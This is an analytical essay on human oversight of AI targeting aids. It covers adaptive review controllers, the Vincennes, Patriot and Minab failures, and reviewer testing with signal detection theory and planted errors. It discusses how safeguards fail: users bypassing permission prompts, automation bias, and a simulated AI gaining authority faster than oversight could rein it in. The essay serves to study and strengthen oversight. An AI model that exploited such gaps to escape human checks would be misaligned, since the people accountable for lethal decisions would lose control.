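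This avoids a sudden change when a score moves from, say, 79 to 80, but it does not make the score more accurate. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images. If such a mistake gets a high score, the controller removes checks from a case that needs them.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 recommendations have high confidence scores, and each human check catches half of the errors that reach it. An army can check every case three times, or check the high-confidence cases once and the rest three times. The second, adaptive scheme needs at most 1,400 checks instead of 3,000, so reviewers could spend about twice as long on each. The last row assumes that the extra time raises each check's catch rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

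| Wrong recommendations approved | Scores accurate: 40 errors among the 800, 60 among the 200 | Scores too high: 160 errors among the 800, 60 among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks on every case | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Adaptive checks, no extra time | 27.5 | 87.5 |
| Adaptive checks, twice the time | 13.6 | 49.6 |

The adaptive scheme nearly matches full checking with the same amount of work when the scores are accurate and reviewers get the extra time. If the scores are too high, it lets through far more errors than full checking, and the final officer cannot correct this without redoing the earlier stages.

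Confidence is also a poor measure of risk. A label with a 95 per cent chance of being right carries a small risk if the vehicle is alone in a desert and a grave one if it is beside a school. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the controller could also take expected civilian harm as an input, and they expect a commander to choose a low tolerance in a crowded city. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose a simpler rule: human authority grows with the possible harm, and in the most dangerous decisions the AI only assists. Under that rule, a high confidence score would never exempt a target near a school from checks.

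The dial may affect the commander as well as the software. Lowrance and colleagues ask whether being able to adjust the system would increase trust in it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper on eye doctors who use AI, cites an experiment that suggests it would. People who believed they had customised a system followed its recommendations more, whether or not the recommendations were right. Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that the controller could learn from how often humans correct it. If reviewers approved everything by habit, it would record few corrections and could rate their input as having little value.

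In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated a different adaptive scheme without human participants. In the simulation, a person and an AI weighed the military advantage of a cyberattack on air defences against the harm to a city that shared the network. The AI's authority changed at a rate of 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty. Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rose at a rate of 0.18. It would still have risen slightly if uncertainty had started at 1.

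The balance between advantage and harm stayed acceptable for about half an hour of simulated time. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight rules could gradually reduce the AI's authority. The system withdrew that authority abruptly, and the balance turned sharply negative. These results depend on the model's assumptions and do not predict how a real headquarters would behave, but they illustrate that a safeguard which responds to rising danger can be set too weakly, or act too late, to prevent it.

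### How much delay a target allows

Many officers would object that this friction leads to deaths, because an enemy rocket launcher can fire or drive away while operators wait for a second reviewer. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between major powers to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them weapons that threaten the force. They consider it overly cautious in some circumstances to have people recheck everything the AI produces.

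The objection is sound for some targets, but delaying a strike on a warehouse often loses nothing because the warehouse cannot move. As a rough example, if 10 of 100 recommendations were wrong and friction raised the catch rate from 36 to 52 per cent, as in the food experiment, it would prevent 1.6 wrongful strikes. If the delay let 2 per cent of the 90 real targets escape, it would lose 1.8 of them. A commander and a lawyer could reasonably disagree about that trade-off, depending on what the escaped targets might do and who would die in the wrongful strikes.

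Planned strikes usually leave time for independent review. Staff normally prepare them 24 to 96 hours ahead, and a ten-minute review takes less than 1 per cent of even the shorter period. Lowrance and colleagues warn that mobile targets will often move in the meantime, which pushes more decisions into the final minutes. Reviewers can still examine in advance why staff believe a vehicle is a launcher, so the last-minute check only has to establish that it is the same vehicle and that nobody has moved next to it.

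In self-defence, troops whose position is about to be overrun may have only seconds to call for fire, and making them pause or write down a reason could get them killed. The checks have to come earlier, when commanders set the rules for opening fire, update the map of protected places and test how well the software recognises the enemy's vehicles. Someone can review the decision afterwards without delaying the next one.

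An interface that waives its checks in an emergency must limit who can declare one. Wallstreetcn reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Soldiers under pressure would have stronger reasons to skip checks than programmers, who do it for convenience. A targeting system could limit each emergency waiver to a single engagement, record who used it and why, and send that record to someone outside the unit.

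## Three field failures and what the operators saw

Crews acting in self-defence have had to rely on whatever their equipment showed them. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter, and in 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab was not in self-defence, but staff still missed a years-old mistake. The evidence on the three failures is uneven. The cruiser's computers recorded the airliner's whole flight, while most of what is known about Minab comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

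### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The official report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

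The recordings show an ordinary flight. The airliner stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. Its transponder, a radio that answers identification queries with a code, sent only code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that both civil and military aircraft use.

The crew had to gather this information from several displays. Four large screens in front of the captain and senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. One large screen showed the air corridor, which was 20 nautical miles wide, as a single line, so an airliner 3.4 miles from the centre could seem to have left its route. The captain later gave that distance as a reason for suspicion.

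Transponder replies also appeared on a separate indicator, which accepted replies only from a distance the operator set by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off but left the indicator set to the airport for almost 90 seconds. During that time, the indicator showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, which intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concludes that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

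The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on the large screen. This turned one doubtful reading into a label that every senior officer could see. An officer who noticed the aircraft climbing stood up and called out that it might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed on the screen.

In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, who reported on aircraft over the ship's internal circuit, repeatedly said that this one was descending. Others remembered a descent too. The operator who broadcast warnings on the military distress frequency recalled almost the reverse of the real flight:

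| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's computers | Altitude the operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The figure of 7,800 feet may have come from the wreck as it fell into the sea. Another crew member also remembered the figure, and Fogarty matches that recollection to the wreck's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The ship nevertheless reported that it had fired on an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

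### The reused track number

The Vincennes's computers first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the data link between the ships kept the second number. About three minutes later, a British ship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds.

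That distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes' crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the ship's computers recorded about 380. Their figures are close to the distant aircraft's speed, which suggests that somebody may have called up the old track number and read out the wrong aircraft's data.

Fogarty rules out a mix-up in the data link, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. An operator could still have used a number whose meaning had changed within minutes, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did so and passed the result to the captain. Fogarty suggests other explanations for the false reports of a descent. One is that the coordinator read out the falling distance and listeners took it for the altitude.

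### Whether the crew rejected correct output

Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion because, in their account, the crew rejected a correct identification. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported a similar view from Pentagon sources, who said overwrought sailors had misread good radar data.

The recordings support part of this. The consoles showed the correct altitude, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown the captain's air-warfare adviser that the aircraft was climbing. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. So at least some of the crew were reading the right numbers aloud while others were about to report a descent.

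Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote in an endorsement printed with Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. It had an altitude, a speed and a code that a fighter could also have used. The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of another of the ship's displays, which they trusted too much. The captain normally left the altitude readout to his operators and did not knowingly dismiss the correct figure. His adviser relied on what the operators told him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," the adviser testified, explaining that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

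The display explains more of the failure. To notice a climb, an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. Operators had to do this during a gun battle, while the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. The aircraft took nearly 40 seconds to go from 16 to 12 miles from the ship, and it climbed only about 1,100 feet in that time. A large screen showing "climbing" would have let the captain check the coordinator's reports at a glance.

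Poor displays do not explain everything, however. The commanding officer of the Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but the altitude he noted shows that a crew could get the right figure from similar data. Two of his operators had identified the aircraft as a civilian flight. They said they told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Nobody passed their view to the Vincennes.

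The adviser's check on the console reports failed. The captain had put his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him so that one person would test those reports, but he also made this officer responsible for reporting by radio to headquarters. According to Fogarty, this reduced the officer's ability to assess the aircraft independently. The officer who now ran the air-defence consoles was inexperienced. In the final two minutes he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while another operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times. The crew spent the resulting delay on the launch sequence and got no new information about the aircraft, so the extra time did not help them reconsider.

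The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and had taken off from an airfield that fighters used. Crowe's view is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's statement that altitude is one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The pilot's silence was also weak evidence, because he was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

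Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted a display that separated crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, and that nobody would face discipline. The side view in the later TADMUS display addresses the same mistake.

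### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each radar track, partly by speed and flight path, and either recommends an engagement or, in automatic mode, launches by itself. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the F-16.

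In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them.

The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through another battery and had only a limited picture of other air traffic.

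The crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Talbert's view that Patriot crews gave too little weight to visible contrary signs only partly fits the Tornado shootdown. The label, the course and the lack of a transponder reply all suggested a missile, and the crew did not have the wider air picture that might have contradicted them. A sceptical operator could have questioned the label, but only if they knew how loosely the software applied it.

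After the Tornado's loss, commanders changed the procedure. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that batteries kept their launchers on standby, so a person had to make them ready before they could fire. On 2 April the software showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On Scharre's account, the order sounded preparatory but served as the final approval to fire. A screen that showed "ready, will fire automatically" beside the order would have made its effect clear.

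In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly, that air-defence units lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq. Operators had learned to trust the software. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

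Those numbers make even rare errors dangerous. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of all missile tracks would then be false, and an operator who trusted the software because it was right 9,999 times out of 10,000 would be badly misled.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which required new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed uncritical trust in the automation and training that rehearsed routine drills. In 2017 he was still arguing that the Army's training fell short of what the job required. His finding of over-reliance is more direct than any from the Vincennes, but it comes from a reconstruction after the event. Nobody had measured how often Patriot crews overruled the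 software when it was wrong.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The fullest account of the causes is Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which draws on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises that investigation. Its headline names AI as the only cause, but its text lists old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI under time pressure.

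US databases recorded the site as part of a military compound, and in 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it military. According to Just Security, the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. By 2026 its civilian use was visible in public satellite images, and the school had been online for years.

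An analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. The correction was therefore stored for almost seven years where people preparing a strike would not come across it.

No public source describes what Maven's screen showed for this site. Manson, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, compares the general display to Google Earth with dots that carry information about each location. If the dot for Minab took its label from the official database, a reviewer would have seen the site labeled as an Iranian military facility. Nobody has said whether the map also offered recent imagery or whether anyone opened it.

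Staff at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking the label against current imagery or intelligence. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, some of them expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. That expectation may explain why they did not check. Failing to check for that reason is an error of omission, which the experiments on automation bias mostly did not test.

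Two other checks were weak or missing. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. NPR (2026), citing a US official, also reports that only one team member remained. Such teams help compile no-strike lists, which include schools. More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, so one person working without a break would have had at most 86 seconds for each. The team could have reviewed planned targets before the war began, but the same person would have had to cover them all.

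Some senior officers may have known about the wider problem. In July, CNN cited three sources who said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats this account, and Common Dreams adds that the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. If this is right, part of the failure happened before any operator opened the target on a screen.

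### Who was to blame at Minab, and how many died

Early reports said AI was not mainly at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected the first speculation about AI, and Lawfare blamed a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. Bloomberg's later findings are compatible with this. The reported problem is that people relied on Maven to detect an error in records that other people had failed to correct. Nobody has shown that Maven mistook an image of a school for one of a barracks.

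For the same reason, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects does little to explain the strike. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the system correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures are relevant to identifying a lorry in a drone video, but at Minab the missiles hit the building on the list, and the listing was wrong.

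Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The first statement may accurately describe the company's duties, but some staff who used Maven apparently did not know where those duties ended. The interface could have shown this, for example with a line beside the label reading "Maven has not checked this record".

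O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release its own conclusions, although officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

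Death tolls differ between sources. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Erfan, following Bloomberg, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. ProPublica reports more than 165 dead, citing Iranian health officials, and UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives 175 or more. The research group Airwars published victims' names and ages, which makes its record the easiest to check. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren.

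### What changed in Maven

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. The military has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

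These changes address the right problem. The school's website and the painted sports field contradicted the database, and software can compare such sources across thousands of targets faster than people can. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst sees a flag and drops the target, the wrong label stays in the database until its maintainers change it, and a team using the same record in another tool may never see the flag.

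The flags also create work. If Maven flagged one in ten of a day's 1,000 targets, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to resolve each flag, the checking would take about 33 hours. A staff as short of time as the one in February might start to dismiss flags without reading them.

Operators may also read too much into the absence of a flag. Staff trusted Maven to flag stale records before it had tools to do this, and now that it has them, staff have more reason to trust it. But the software can find contradictions only in the sources it has, so it would not flag a clinic that opened last month and has no website or roof sign. The display should therefore distinguish "checked against imagery from this week, no conflict found" from "no recent source available", since both might otherwise appear as a target without a warning.

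No published test shows how many outdated records the new version catches. Larry Lewis, a former State and Defense Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". The changes to Maven suggest that militaries can get such features quite quickly if they ask.

### Faults that a screen could have exposed

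An interface can help stop a mistake only if it receives the contrary evidence and someone has the time and authority to act on it. The main faults in the three cases differ on these points.

| Fault | Type | What a better interface could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: false report of a descent | Display and teamwork | Shown altitude and "climbing" on the captain's screen |
| Vincennes: military code attached to the airliner | Display | Shown that the reply came from the airport's distance |
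| Patriot: broad criteria for a missile | Software rules | Shown which criteria the track met, without correcting them |
| Patriot: launchers readied in automatic mode | Display and procedure | Warned that the order would cause a launch |
| Patriot: battery without its own communications | Equipment | Shown that the air picture was incomplete |
| Minab: school listed as military | Data | Shown the record's age and the conflicting imagery |
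| Minab: 2019 correction in an unconnected tool | Data | Nothing, until someone linked the two systems |
| Minab: one person on the civilian-harm team | Staffing | Shown that no specialist had reviewed the target |
| Minab: warnings reportedly bypassed | Orders | Blocked the target until someone rechecked it |

The Vincennes is the strongest case for redesign, because the computers already had the correct altitude and a few words on a large screen would have shown it to the captain. At Minab, a provenance panel with the date of the last check might have stopped a careful analyst. It would have done less to stop commanders who, according to CNN, went ahead knowing that much of the intelligence was old. Only a rule enforced by the software, such as refusing to release a building as a target unless someone had checked it against recent imagery, would have slowed them down, and the commanders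 would probably have had the authority to waive it.

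## How to test whether review catches errors

Testing whether Maven's new warnings work would require showing reviewers some records known to be outdated and counting how many they reject. Armed forces and their suppliers usually report other measures, such as how fast a system works, how much users like it, or how accurately it labels objects.

### Speed, satisfaction and accuracy

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) recounts that after the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg, "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". But review can get faster because the screen puts the evidence in one place or because reviewers have stopped opening it, and measuring review time alone can't show which.

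User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether review catches errors. Everyone in the 1998 TADMUS usability test enjoyed the display, even though it fell short of its goals for the completion of ordinary tasks.

The software's accuracy determines how many errors reach the reviewer, but not how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer's overall accuracy is also a poor measure of this, because someone who approves everything can score higher than someone who catches most of the errors. If 95 per cent of recommendations are right, a reviewer who approves them all without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound recommendations will be right about 93 per cent of the time.

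### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell two kinds of thing apart, provides a better test than the catch rate alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In target review, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Testers need both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

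The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. For sound recommendations these amounts form a bell curve, and for wrong ones they form a second bell curve further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, describes how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods for working both out:

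d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones at all. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means leaning towards rejecting. (Some papers reverse the sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means that a person tends to accept advice.)

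Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Day team | Night team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 35 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | About 48 of 950 (5%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| z(catch rate) | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| z(false rejection rate) | −1.64 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.9 | 1.5 |
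| Criterion, c | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Correct decisions overall | 93.3% | 94.6% |

The night team makes more correct decisions overall than the day team but lets through 15 more errors, mostly because of its criterion. If it kept its sensitivity of 1.5 but adopted the day team's criterion, it would catch about 26 errors instead of 15, but it would also reject about 69 sound recommendations instead of 19.

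A commander needs to know both the reviewers' sensitivity and their criterion because the remedies differ. Low sensitivity suggests that reviewers need better evidence, more time or more training. A high criterion suggests that they see the problems but feel they must approve anyway, perhaps because a superior expects it.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. A formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, can be simplified to:

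best threshold = (sound ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of rejecting a sound one ÷ cost of approving a wrong one)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if a recommendation is wrong than if it is sound before the reviewer should reject it. If the evidence for wrong and sound recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width, a team's actual threshold is e^(c × d′), about 3.7 for the day team and 7.2 for the night team. There are 950 ÷ 50 = 19 sound recommendations for each wrong one. The day team therefore acts as though approving a wrong recommendation were about five times as bad as rejecting a sound one (19 ÷ 3.7), and the night team as though it were less than three times as bad (19 ÷ 7.2).

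If a commander thinks a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a lost target, the best threshold is 1, which means a criterion of zero. At that setting, with its present sensitivity, the day team would catch about 41 of the 50 errors and reject about 163 sound recommendations. Many commanders would object to losing so many targets, but they have to state the trade-off they want in order to do the calculation.

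An interface can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 members of the British public word puzzles in which they judged whether 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift.

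In targeting, the equivalent would be an analyst who confirms "missile launcher" on weaker evidence because the software proposed it. The experiment differs considerably from that situation, since it used puzzles and lay people. Its participants also started out very reluctant to say a theme was present, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that shift is a harmful bias depends on the consequences of a false "yes", which in targeting could include deaths.

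Sensitivity also needs a small correction when a test contains few errors. A reviewer who catches all ten errors in a test has a catch rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, giving 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 95 per cent.

### Planting errors

Nobody knows which recommendations in a live queue are wrong, so testers have to plant wrong ones. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these planted threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The machines added a fake threat to 2.9 per cent of bag images. The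 screeners knew about the programme but not which images contained a fake.

With about 100 planted threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill and the rest was chance. That is enough to sort screeners roughly into stronger and weaker groups. For decisions about a person's job or retraining, Buser and colleagues highly recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390.

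The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted errors are a useful measure, provided the fakes are hard enough to spot. A test that nearly everyone passes cannot separate good screeners from poor ones. Realism is also a problem, since screeners in an earlier survey said that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

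A wrong targeting recommendation can be harder to fake for a test than a gun in a baggage scan, because the error may be in a document rather than in the image. A useful test would include several types of error.

| Planted case | Example | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread picture | A water tanker labelled "missile launcher" | Look at the whole vehicle |
| Old record | A clinic still listed as a barracks | Open the newest imagery |
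| Repeated evidence | Three reports drawn from one drone video | Trace each report to its source |
| Missing entry | A school absent from the no-strike list | Check the surroundings independently |
| Sound but odd | A real launcher under an unusual cover | Approve it |

Reviewers need access to evidence of each mistake, or they can catch it only by luck. Testers should also report the catch rate for each type of error separately. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of misread pictures and 20 per cent of old records, their overall catch rate is 50 per cent when the two are equally common but 35 per cent when three-quarters of the errors are old records. A good average could hide a failure to catch old records, the weakness that mattered at Minab.

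The test has to match the pace of the real job, so reviewers should work a normal shift with the usual queue, radio and chat messages. Wrong recommendations should also be about as rare as testers expect them to be in the field, because people are more likely to miss errors they rarely see.

Rare errors make the test long. To estimate a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, testers need:

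1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92.2, or 93 planted errors

If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the test needs 1,860 of them to include 93 errors. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 310 hours, or two eight-hour shifts for 20 reviewers. Each reviewer would see fewer than five errors, so the test would measure the team's performance but give little information about any one person's. The margin of error would be somewhat wider than ten percentage points, because answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

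Comparing two screens takes more planted errors than testing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent in the share of errors caught, testers would need roughly 350 planted errors on each screen. Such tests are inexpensive by the standards of a weapons programme, but they require far more planted errors than most published experiments on displays have used.

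### Keeping planted errors away from weapons

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes testing airport screeners with fake threats. When a screener spots a fake, the machine reveals it and the screener examines the real bag again without it. If the screener misses the fake, a message appears, so the miss does little harm. In targeting, a reviewer who misses a fake approves a strike on something harmless, and the software may be able to pass the order straight to an aircraft.

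The safest test uses a replica of the review system with no connection to weapons or operational databases. Testers copy past cases in which investigators have since established the facts, alter some of them, and present them to reviewers at the usual pace. However, reviewers know they are being tested and may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night several weeks into a war.

Planting errors in the live queue would capture that ordinary behaviour, but it would need several safeguards that do not depend on one another:

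- The planted case shows a position on the map but contains no coordinates that a weapon could use.
- It carries a hidden mark, and the software that sends targets onward refuses anything with that mark.
- The screen reveals the fake as soon as the first reviewer decides, before a specialist or commander sees it.
- Testers use only planned targets with days to spare, never moving ones or cases of self-defence.
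- Someone outside the unit keeps the list and confirms after each shift that every fake is gone.

Even so, an analyst might copy a line from a fake report into another database without the mark that shows it is fake. At Minab a false label stayed in official records for years, so this risk deserves more weight than the chance that someone fires a missile at a fictional target. The replica is the better choice for most armed forces.

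An audit can estimate the catch rate, the share of real errors that reviewers catch, without planting any. Suppose reviewers approve 950 of 1,000 recommendations and reject 50. Independent analysts recheck all 50 rejected recommendations and find that 20 were wrong. They also recheck a random sample of 200 approved ones and find four errors, which suggests about 19 among all 950. The catch rate is then 20 ÷ (20 + 19), or 51 per cent. Because the sample contained only four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 79 per cent. The analysts would also need better evidence than the first reviewers had, or they would miss the same mistakes.

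### People, software and both together

A good catch rate does not show that people and software do better together than either would alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how far it reduces harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways it can reduce harm. A person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone.

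To test whether review catches errors, researchers need to run the same cases under three conditions, with people alone, software alone and both together. The cases must include objects that the software did not flag, or the test will miss errors of omission. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 objects are valid targets.

| | Valid targets missed | Other objects nominated | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
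| People alone | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Software alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both together | 45 | 20 | 65 |

By total mistakes, adding people makes the software slightly worse. By harmless objects nominated for attack, it halves the danger.

Averages from real studies look a little like the last column. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis, pools 1,955 comparisons of people working with AI and people working alone. On average, people with AI did better by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

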